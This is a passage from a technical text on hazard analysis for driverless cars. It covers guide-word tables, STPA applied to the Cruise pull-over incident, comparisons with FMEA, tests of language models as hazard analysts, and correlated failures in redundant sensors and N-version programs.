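The same method works for a pedestrian between parked vehicles. In the invented example below, each guide word leads to a deviation, then to an insufficiency it might expose, and then to a condition a tester can set up.

| Guide word and parameter | Deviation | Possible insufficiency | Triggering condition to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (contrast) | The child's coat is as dark as the van behind her | The detector relies on a clear outline | Dark-coated dummy against a dark van, in light below 10 lux |
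| More (light) | Low sun shines through the gap into the camera | The image is overexposed | Sun less than 10° above the horizon and within 15° of the car's heading |
| Part of (body) | A bonnet hides all but her head and one shoulder | The detector needs to see more of a person | Child-sized dummy with 20% of its body visible |
| Other than (shape) | She is carrying a large box | The training data contains few such outlines | Dummy holding a box that covers its torso |
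| Where else (position) | She is crouching by a bumper to pick up a ball | The detector has learned mainly from people standing up | Dummy 60 cm high at the corner of a bumper |

A test also needs a pass mark, or testers might accept a detection that comes too late to help. In the earlier example, the car could stop from 17 mph if perception reported a person at least 6.4 metres ahead. If the dummy comes into view at 8 metres, the detector has about 0.2 seconds to report it, which is the time the car takes to cover the 1.6 metres in between.

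Each row is only a suspected hazard until a test fails. The detector may handle the box well, in which case the team has a documented result and can move on. If the detector misses the crouching child, retraining it with more such images may help. Slowing down at the gap would also help, and it would protect children in postures that the table leaves out.

### Working from both ends

A SOTIF analysis can start from a known insufficiency and look for its triggers. Suppose engineers know that their detector needs to see half of a person's body. They then ask what on a residential street could hide more than half, and may list bonnets, hedges, wheelie bins, open car doors and banks of snow. Most of these are likely to be real triggers because the weakness is real. However, engineers can only use this method for weaknesses that have already been discovered.

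The analysis can also start from a condition and look for the insufficiency. For example, the engineers can trace the effects of heavy rain through the sensors, the perception software, the planner and the brakes, asking at each point what could go wrong. This can reveal unknown weaknesses, but only for conditions the engineers have listed, and most conditions will turn out to be harmless. Results from one direction are useful in the other. If rain turns out to produce false lidar points, the engineers can look for other possible causes, such as spray from a lorry or steam from a drain.

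Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, work through a small case of this kind. Their robot vehicle uses four lidars to detect obstacles and brakes if one is too close. They assume a one-way road, a stationary object, clear weather and dry asphalt. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*),

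where *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the acceleration that the robot might still have during that time, and *b* its braking deceleration. For their values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², this comes to about 40 metres.

They then change the weather, one condition at a time. The conditions come from a database that divides broad categories into narrower ones, such as environment into weather, weather into snow, and snow into heavy snow. For each condition, they record the affected part of the system, the hazard and a possible measure.

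| Condition | Limitation | Hazard | Suggested measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy snow: visibility under 0.5 km and more than 5 mm of precipitation an hour | The lidars cannot see far enough | The robot cannot stop before the obstacle | Add radar |
| Heavy fog: visibility under 0.2 km | The lidars report fog as objects | The robot brakes for nothing | Improve object detection and add other sensors |
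| Heavy rain: more than 7.6 mm an hour | Wet asphalt lengthens the braking distance | The robot cannot stop before the obstacle | Recognise rain and adjust the safe distance |

In the rain case, the perception may be working, but the value of *b* is wrong. If wet asphalt reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s² (an invented value), the robot needs about 57 metres to stop and starts braking 17 metres too late.

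Numerical thresholds make the conditions testable, but they have to be linked to the system's limits. A visibility of 500 metres is more than ten times the distance the robot needs, so engineers would have to measure how much snow it takes to reduce the lidar's range to 40 metres. Changing one condition at a time makes causes easier to identify, but it misses hazards that occur only when two conditions are present at once.

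### From a list of conditions to a model of causes

The database of Expósito Jiménez and colleagues is a *taxonomy*, in which heavy snow is a kind of snow and snow is a kind of weather. An *ontology* also records other relations, for example that a van can hide a person, that a parked vehicle can have people in it, and that a wet road reflects light. Software can use these relations to discard impossible combinations and to generate ones that a taxonomy would not suggest, such as a person hidden by the vehicle she has just left. It can't use a relation that nobody entered, so if the ontology doesn't link parked vehicles to passengers, the software will never place a child behind a car door.

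An ontology describes what can happen, but it usually contains no probabilities. For these, engineers can use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. In a network for missed detections, arrows might run from occlusion and reflection to "missed". The table gives the probability of a miss for every combination of occlusion and reflection, such as a largely hidden vehicle and no reflection. Experts usually draw the arrows, and the probabilities come from counting recorded cases.

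In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues use such a network to look for triggers the experts have left out. They recorded traffic with four lidars on the roof of a car, mostly on European highways. A neural network detected vehicles in the lidar data, and the researchers counted a labelled vehicle as missed if no detection matched it. The paper gives the size of the dataset as around twenty thousand instances, but its breakdown adds up to 200,508.

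The experts' first network had seven variables. Weather affected the road surface and the light, which affected reflection. Reflection, occlusion and truncation (part of the vehicle being outside the sensor's view) affected whether the detector missed the vehicle. The researchers learned the probabilities from a random 80% of the data and tested the network on the other 20%.

The test looks for results that are improbable under the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector missed 2% of the fully visible vehicles in the training data, and that 1% of all training cases had an outcome at least as improbable as such a miss. A miss of a fully visible vehicle in the test data then has a p-value of about 1%. Adee and colleagues treat values up to 5% as surprising, and flag a scene if more than 5% of its cases are surprising. If the detector misses three of ten fully visible vehicles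 in one scene, the known causes do not explain the misses well, and something else in the scene may be responsible.

A scene may also exceed the 5% limit by chance, since a single surprising result is enough in a scene with ten vehicles. People therefore have to look at every flagged scene. In the run that flagged the most scenes for missed vehicles, the experts could suggest a new trigger in 33 of the 62 scenes and found no explanation in the other 29. They named dense traffic and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each.

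To test a suggestion, the researchers added it to the network, relearned the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes. Fewer flagged scenes mean that the new network explains the data better.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic density as a cause of misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density as a cause of occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
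| Traffic density as a cause of reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting as a cause of misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, as a cause of misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed as a cause of misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density seems a reasonable addition, though the test does not prove that it causes misses. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, missing variable might cause the effect. The random split is another weakness, because it can put the same rare kind of scene in both the training and test data. The network has then already learned from such scenes, so they look less surprising in the test.

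### Searching for groups of errors

Adee and colleagues grouped their cases by scene, while other searches let software form the groups. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups images whose numbers are close. Engineers then calculate the model's error rate for each group and check what the images in the groups with the highest rates have in common.

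An average can hide such a group. For example, a detector that misses 200 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians has an error rate of 2%. If 150 of the 10,000 are holding umbrellas and the detector misses 30 of those, its error rate for them is 20%, but fixing the problem would lower the overall rate only to 1.7%. An analyst with a list might have thought of umbrellas, but the search would find this group even if no one had.

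It would also find groups whose error rates are high only by chance. Suppose the true error rate is 2% everywhere and the software forms 100 groups of 50 pedestrians. About two of the groups will contain four or more misses, a rate of at least 8%. Someone who looks at those images will probably find something they share. The engineers should therefore test the suspected trigger on fresh examples, and accept it only if the error rate is high on those as well.

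This kind of search cannot find a group that has no cases in the data. In the lidar study, only 863 of the 200,508 cases (about 0.4%) came from urban roads, and the experts said they needed more data to decide whether the setting mattered. The study concerned vehicles, so it included no cases of children stepping out between them.

Missing labels have a similar effect. If annotators skipped people who were mostly out of sight, the data may contain hundreds of half-hidden children, but a detector that misses them makes no recorded error. A low error rate in every group is therefore no evidence about people whom neither the detector nor the annotators marked. In the lidar study, the experts also noted labelling mistakes eight times in the scenes flagged for missed vehicles.

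### How complete a list can be

The 884 combinations in Zendel and colleagues' checklist cover every guide word for every parameter, but the team chose the 17 guide words and the 52 parameters. They present the checklist as a way to ensure that test data is complete, which is too strong if they mean complete with respect to the world. For instance, the seven locations do not include the training data, although it largely determines what a learned detector can recognise. The team did not regard the list as final, and Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, reports that it had grown to about 1,500 entries by 2018.

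Choices about scope can exclude whole kinds of failure from a hazard analysis. For stereo vision, the analysts considered single pairs of images and left out most hazards that involve time. That was sensible for their task, but the same choice for Uber's test car would have excluded the failure in Tempe, where the software discarded a woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Viewed one at a time, the classifications might have looked like ordinary mistakes.

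Adding more parameters and guide words doesn't fully solve the problem. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns that too many guide words can make a study as questionable as too few, and that the number of deviations can become very large. It also stresses that the study depends heavily on the analysts' ability. In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues propose using machine learning to combine guide words with known hazardous events, but they present only a concept, without results.

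Counting entries, like counting unknown scenarios, is a poor way to measure danger, because a rainbow and a half-hidden child each count as one.

The best argument for a list is that it reveals gaps in the data that further collection might never close. If Adee and colleagues had doubled their recordings on the same mix of roads, they would have gained about 200,000 cases, fewer than 900 of them urban. They could not have detected this shortage from the overall error rate. A list with an entry for urban streets would have shown it before they started driving, much as the stereo checklist identified fifty situations that years of data collection had not supplied in usable form.

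This argument holds only for situations that somebody has listed. In his doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), Adee distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to limited knowledge, and puts complete ignorance in a third category, "ontological uncertainty".

Data can sometimes suggest a triggering condition that a team left out of its guide-word table. In the scenes that the lidar test flagged for missed vehicles, the experts noted cars loaded on a trailer five times. A team might have thought of this using the guide words "as well as" or "where else", but it could easily have considered only cars standing on the road. The researchers could not test whether loaded trailers led to missed vehicles because they had no labels for them, so the next step was to label some.

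## Finding hazards in planning and human support with control-structure analysis

Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater, slowed down and still drove into it. The mistake was in the command that followed the detection, so guide words for glare or fog would not have exposed it. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a hazard analysis built around commands, including those that people give. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for engineers, with examples mostly from aviation.

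### Four steps at the parked row

The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a person, and which hazards could lead to them. At the parked row, the hazard is still that the car passes a gap too fast. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about ten hazards and leaving components out of the list. "Brake failure" is only one possible cause of a hazard, and a team that starts with it may never consider the case where the brakes work but receive no command.

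The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of which people and components command which others. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In a driverless taxi service, operations staff decide where and when the fleet drives, a remote assistant can permit a stopped car to proceed, and the planner commands the brakes, steering and motor. Analysts can sometimes spot a problem from the diagram alone. For example, the assistant may be allowed to send a car forward but unable to see the road just in front of its bumper, or may see trouble but have no command to stop the car.

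In the third step, the team asks when each command would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways. The table applies them to two commands, using invented entries.

| | Planner: slow down | Remote assistant: proceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The car keeps its speed at a gap from which somebody could step out | A stopped car blocks a crossing, and people walk round it into traffic |
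| Given | The car brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind | A child is crouching in front of the bumper |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The car slows only when it is level with the gap | The assistant's picture is four seconds old, and somebody has since stepped into the road |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car speeds up after the first of four gaps | The permission still holds a minute later, when children have reached the car |

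Each entry is an *unsafe control action*, made unsafe by its context. The context must describe the real situation (a child is in front of the bumper), not the assistant's estimate of it. Inverting the entry gives the constraint that the assistant must not let the car proceed while anybody is in front of it.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". That is believable, since a command is either given or not, and a given command can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof doesn't cover the contexts, so somebody still has to think of the crouching child, just as somebody had to choose the parameters for the guide words.

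The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may have failed, its rules may be wrong, or another controller may have given it a bad instruction. It may also have a mistaken *process model*, which is its internal picture of what it controls and its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas use the word "beliefs" for software controllers as well as human ones, and in software these are the values the program treats as true. At the parked row, the planner might keep its speed because the detector has found nobody and the program treats "nobody detected" as "nobody there".

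For each false belief, the team then asks what feedback should have corrected it and why it did not. The feedback may be wrong or late, the controller may misread it, or the designers may never have provided any. The team also considers correct commands that have no effect, such as full braking on ice.

This last step is the hardest to do thoroughly. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, to help new analysts who get stuck and to make gaps in the scenarios easier to find.

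### Planners whose parts all work

Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which every part behaved as designed. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensors on the landing legs. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals in these sensors. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

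Learned planners are likely to produce accidents of this kind. A neural network that turns a traffic scene into a path has no component whose failure would be called "passes the gap too fast". The third step of STPA avoids this difficulty because it compares only the command with the real situation. A team can require the car to slow beside a gap without knowing anything about the network's parameters, and testers can check whether it does.

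The fourth step works less well for such planners. In hand-written software, an engineer can often find the variable whose value misrepresents the situation. A network that maps images directly to a path may have no such variable, but the team can still examine what information the network receives. If nothing in its input or training indicates whether a parked car is occupied, the network cannot slow down specifically for occupied cars, and the team can report the missing feedback as a finding.

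### The pull-over in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

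In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024) published a technical review it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The times below are measured from the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
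| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software was following its plan for collisions, which was to estimate the severity from facts such as the type of object and the side of the car that had been hit. After a serious collision it would make an emergency stop and stay there, and after a less serious one it would move to the edge of the outermost lane, away from traffic. Engineers call such a stable, safer state a *minimal risk condition*, and pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach one.

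The command was unsafe in one context, when a person was under the car. It belongs in the second row of the table, as a command that leads to a hazard when given.

The decisive error was the software's inference that the taxi had been hit from the side. Just before contact, the lidars used for this inference detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and chose the milder response. The software also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, because its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly. Misclassification, which mattered so much in Tempe, made no difference to the pull-over because Cruise's software treated every non-vehicle object as it would a pedestrian.

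The third step would have raised the problem, because analysts would have had to ask when pulling over after a collision would hurt somebody. One answer is that the person the car has just hit may be underneath it. In the fourth step, analysts ask how the software would know. A camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The taxi finally stopped under a rule for malfunctions, because the software reacted to a wheel turning differently from the others as it would have to a defect in the car.

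Correcting only the side-impact error would not remove the hazard, because a person hit at the side can also fall under a rear wheel. A better constraint is that after hitting a person, the car must not move until its sensors or a human has located that person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* likewise suggests waiting for remote confirmation.

The control structure shows how that confirmation would have to work. According to interview notes, two of Cruise's remote assistants said that the car moved after the impact and that one could "see and hear bumps". The information may therefore well have reached people, although the lawyers who investigated Cruise's conduct could not interview the assistants to check. But the taxi had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, which is too short for anyone to veto a manoeuvre. Staying put therefore has to be the default,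 with a human command needed to release the car. A car that never pulls over may be hit from behind. That risk is small on a city street with a 25 mph limit and much larger on a freeway, so the constraint might need a different form there.

The analysis above has the benefit of hindsight, since it focuses on the pull-over because that command is known to have gone wrong. A team working before the accident would have had to examine many commands, each in many contexts. It might have missed this one, or recorded it and dismissed it as too unlikely. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case, however, and the context was not far-fetched. According to Exponent's review for Cruise, an alert driver would have realised that there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without looking. Still, nobody can show from the accident that STPA would have prevented it.

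Exponent thinks the taxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her completely, because the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. The planner checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the taxi's path, but it did not consider that they might collide with each other, although their predicted paths had become consistent with a collision. An STPA team could have found this gap by asking when *not* slowing down is unsafe.

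Exponent's judgements about avoidability warrant some caution. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that the public version is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. The timeline is probably more reliable, and it counts against Exponent's more favourable conclusion.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The obvious alternative to STPA is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which analysts go through a system part by part, list the ways each part can fail, and trace the effects of each failure. Slides hosted by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, assign scenarios that are "unsafe but not unreliable" to STPA and failures that endanger nobody to FMEA.

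In practice, the boundary depends on what the analysts count as a failure. An FMEA of Cruise's collision detector could have listed "reports a side impact when the impact is frontal" and found that this error could make the car pull over with someone underneath it. A team that listed only failed sensors and broken cables would have missed this hazard.

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the many comparisons they know of, their method, STPA, found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, using much less time and far fewer resources. As evidence, they point to presentations at MIT workshops on STPA. Two studies by other researchers had more mixed results.

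*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures behind it. At the University of Stuttgart, 21 students were trained in the methods and used them to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA. STPA also took the longest, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners.

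The result supports STPA for software, but 21 students are a small group and may work differently from professionals. The researchers planned a follow-up with industrial experts. Their measures included recall, the share of the correct answers that a participant finds. Calculating recall requires a list of correct answers, so a method gets no credit for finding a requirement that is missing from the list. A higher recall for STPA also would not show whether FMEA found anything that STPA missed, and a team needs to know that before it drops FMEA.

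In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system, which brakes or warns when a car is about to hit something, and compared the results with those of an earlier STPA of the same system. In that STPA, reported in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman and co-authors had found 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step and judged the effort moderate. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues concluded that the two methods deliver similar results.

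This was a case study of one system, and the STPA came first. Sulaman was an author of both studies, so the FMEA may not have been fully independent of what STPA had already found, and that would make the results look more alike. "Similar" also leaves the size of the overlap open. If two methods each find 50 hazards and share 45, a team can reasonably choose the cheaper one. If they share 25, using both raises the total from 50 to 75. (These numbers are invented.)

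The evidence is therefore a reason to use STPA on planning software and human commands, where its questions fit. It is not a reason to abandon FMEA for the parts that can break, since a brake hose can leak even when the braking system's constraints are perfect.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Both methods are slow because people have to think of the contexts, and a language model can write a hundred of them in a minute. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, cites a 2023 study of whether language models can assist in hazard analysis, and later work on their use for HAZOP, FMEA and STPA. Results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

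The most detailed recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 3,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in industrial projects under ISO 26262, the standard for faults. All the cases concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but they vary in circumstances such as the manoeuvre, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby.

Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, received the circumstances and three worked examples. They first had to describe the hazardous event, its physical consequence and the people at risk. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared each description with the engineers' and scored it from 0 to 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers.

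When the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, they nearly always identified the people at risk, scoring between 0.96 and 1.00. With written reasoning, one model scored only 0.68. For the chain of causes that led from the circumstances to the event, the best score was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the judge's five-point scale. That score is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' statement that the models generally do well at generating hazardous events. They also report that the models leave out details on which the scenario depends. A sentence such as "the car accelerates and hits a road user" would identify the right people in many of the cases without explaining how the event came about.

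The models also had to rate the risk. ISO 26262 derives a safety level from how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs, and how well the people involved could still prevent the harm. The levels run from A to D, with QM below them for risks that ordinary quality management can handle. The best result was a macro-F1 of 0.261 out of 1. This measure weights every level equally, so a model cannot score well by getting only the most common one right. The engineers who reviewed the cases agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

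Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering raised the share of level A to C cases that they wrongly rated as QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Some models still became more accurate overall, because the data contain many QM cases and a model that answers QM more often gets more of them right. An engineer who looked only at accuracy might therefore have chosen the setting in which the models miss more of the dangerous cases.

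These results are good evidence against letting such models rate risks unsupervised, but weaker evidence about how well they find hazards. Wu and colleagues supplied the malfunction, so no model had to discover one. The judge also scored the models on agreement with what the engineers had written, so a valid hazard the engineers had overlooked could lower a model's score. The study doesn't show what share of the models' suggestions would have been useful or wrong in a real project, or how many hazards the models would have missed. To find out, researchers could have some teams work alone and others with a model, then ask independent experts to judge all the hazards without knowing where they came from.

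A model may still be worth using because a bad suggestion does little harm if engineers catch it, and a good one may prevent an injury. A team that has considered only walking pedestrians may need just one suggestion about a person under the car to notice the gap. But checking suggestions takes time. For example, if a model proposes 200 unsafe control actions and each takes ten minutes to assess, the engineers will need more than 33 hours (these figures are also invented), and a tired team may start accepting whatever sounds right.

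The greater concern is that models repeat hazards people have already written about. If a current model suggests that a robotaxi might drag someone while pulling over, that may only be because its training data included reports of the Cruise collision. The suggestion is little evidence that a model would have identified the danger in September 2023, before the collision. A fair test would use accidents that happened after the model's training ended, or systems nobody has published anything about.

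A long, fluent list can also make the work look finished. Engineers can guard against this by writing their own list first and using the model only to add to it, never to remove a hazard or lower its rating. They can also count how many of the model's additions hold up when checked. If none do, that is evidence about how well the model finds hazards, but it doesn't show that the team's own list is complete.

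The model and engineers themselves form a control structure, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. Its controllers include the language model, the software that validates the output and the engineer on call. The analysis found a model call that nobody logs, a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the results, and a command given too early, which emails a report while validation errors remain unresolved.

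## Analysing rare combinations and safeguards that fail together

Teams using guide words and control structures mostly consider one deviation or one command at a time. Designers then add a second sensor, or a person who can step in, so that a single mistake doesn't hurt anybody. The remaining risk depends on how often these safeguards fail together, which can be far more often than if they failed independently.

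### Fault trees and the AND gate

A *fault tree* links an unwanted event to its causes through gates. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes when all of them must occur. For the parked row, the top event might be "the car does not brake for a child in its path". Below it, an OR gate joins "perception does not detect the child", "the planner does not act on the detection" and "the brakes fail". If the car has a camera and a lidar and reacts to a detection from either, the perception failure has an AND gate below it, because both sensors must miss the child.

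Analysts can then calculate the probability of the top event. For rare causes under an OR gate they add the probabilities. Under an AND gate the rule is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*).

The last term can be replaced with plain *P*(*B*) only if the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by the camera makes a miss by the lidar no more or less likely. If each channel misses one child in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the joint rate is one in 100 million. If the lidar instead misses exactly the same children as the camera, the joint rate is one in 10,000 and the lidar adds nothing, although the diagram is the same as in the independent case.

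### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Multiplying the rates would greatly reduce the testing needed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-systems maker Mobileye, makes the best-known argument for doing so. The paper sets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the probability of an accident caused by the car's own errors. Checking this directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars.

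Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote deciding whether a situation is dangerous. The car then overlooks a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses it with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two miss it is at most 3*p*², because there are three possible pairs. The same limit applies to false alarms, so the limit for both kinds of error together is 6*p*². To allow for some dependence, they assume that any two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the limit becomes 6*cp*². They conclude that testing each subsystem separately reduces the number of examples needed from 10⁹ to about 10⁵.

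The conclusion depends on *c*. If *c* is 1, each subsystem can fail about once in 77,000 hours and still meet the target. If *c* is 1,000, each can fail only about once in 2.4 million hours. At that value of *c*, subsystems that fail once in 100,000 hours give a total failure rate 600 times the target.

The paper gives physical reasons for a small *c*. Radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in it and a lidar tends to report objects that don't exist. This argument is plausible for fog but weaker for heavy snow. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues listed heavy snow as a condition in which their lidars could not see far enough, and a camera can't see far in it either. Both sensors would also miss a child hidden behind a van.

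*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) gives a simpler version with two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. Weast calculates that if each channel fails once in 10⁴ hours, both fail together once in 10⁸ hours, and that a fleet of 100 vehicles could prove the rate for each channel in a few months. He puts human drivers at one injury crash in 50,000 hours, so the combination would be 2,000 times better (he writes 10,000). With a *c* of 1,000, the combination would fail once in 10⁵ hours, only twice as good as a human driver.

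Some designers use redundancy without relaxing the demands on each channel. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's system, which also uses a majority vote over sensor channels but requires every channel to keep its original level of integrity.

### The covariance formula

A value of 1,000 for *c* may sound extreme, but it follows easily once some situations are harder than others. Let *a* be the probability that the camera channel misses a person in a given situation, and *b* the same probability for the lidar channel. Suppose that within one situation only unrelated chance effects remain, such as noise in each sensor. Both channels then miss the person with probability *ab*. Averaged over all situations, in the proportions in which the car meets them, the joint rate is E[*ab*]. The covariance of *a* and *b* is defined as E[*ab*] − E[*a*]E[*b*], so

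*P*(both fail) = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

The first term is the product of the two overall miss rates, which would be the probability that both channels miss if they failed independently. The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

Eckhardt and Lee published the original model in 1985, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If the teams work in the same way, *a* and *b* are equal in every situation and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Independently written programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally difficult. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. The covariance can then be negative, because one method may do well where the other does badly.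 This is the best theoretical argument for pairing a camera with a radar rather than with a second camera.

In the invented example below, all the misses fall in 0.1% of situations.

| Situations | Share | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| All others | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

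The joint rate is a thousand times the one in 100 million expected if the channels failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the covariance. If the lidar's hard situations were a different 0.1%, the two channels would never miss the same person. Each channel's overall miss rate would still be one in 10,000, so testing each channel separately, as both Mobileye papers propose, would not distinguish these cases.

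Engineers therefore have to test the channels on the same encounters. In 200,000 encounters the camera would miss about 20 people, and in the example the lidar would also miss two of them. If the channels failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.002, so even one would be strong evidence of dependence. But finding none would be only weak evidence of independence, because if the true rate of joint misses were one in 100,000, a test of this size would still find none about one time in seven. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

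The formula also leaves out links within a situation, such as a shared power cable or clock, or software that always gives the camera priority over the lidar.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had already relied on independence in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Programs that passed 200 random tests entered the experiment and were then run on a million more. The researchers checked the outputs against those of another program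 that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together in two of the tests.

Programs written at different universities also failed together, so sharing a classroom does not explain the pattern. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. By chance they should have failed on the same test about twice, but they did so 325 times. Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when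 the angle between them is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, which is the idea behind the covariance formula.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. One can calculate from their tables that an average program failed about 700 tests per million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. The pair's rate is about 50 times lower, but if the programs had failed independently, it would have been less than one per million.

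Most of the students had little professional experience, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other applications and does not show N-version programming to be useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of describing it inaccurately. The debate is relevant again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with them.

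### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

Learned models could coincide even more than the students' programs, because developers often train them on overlapping data. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five detectors of different designs on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. The first detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4% of objects in an average image, and all five were wrong together on 4.4%. If all five had erred independently at the first one's rate, the figure would have been about 0.03%. (The others' rates differ somewhat, so this is only a rough comparison.)

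Pairing models of similar design helped less. YOLOv8n and an older version from the same family were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different design, were both wrong on only 7.8%. Running YOLOv8n on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres from the centre, left 9.7% of objects wrong, so for these images using a different design helped more than moving the camera.

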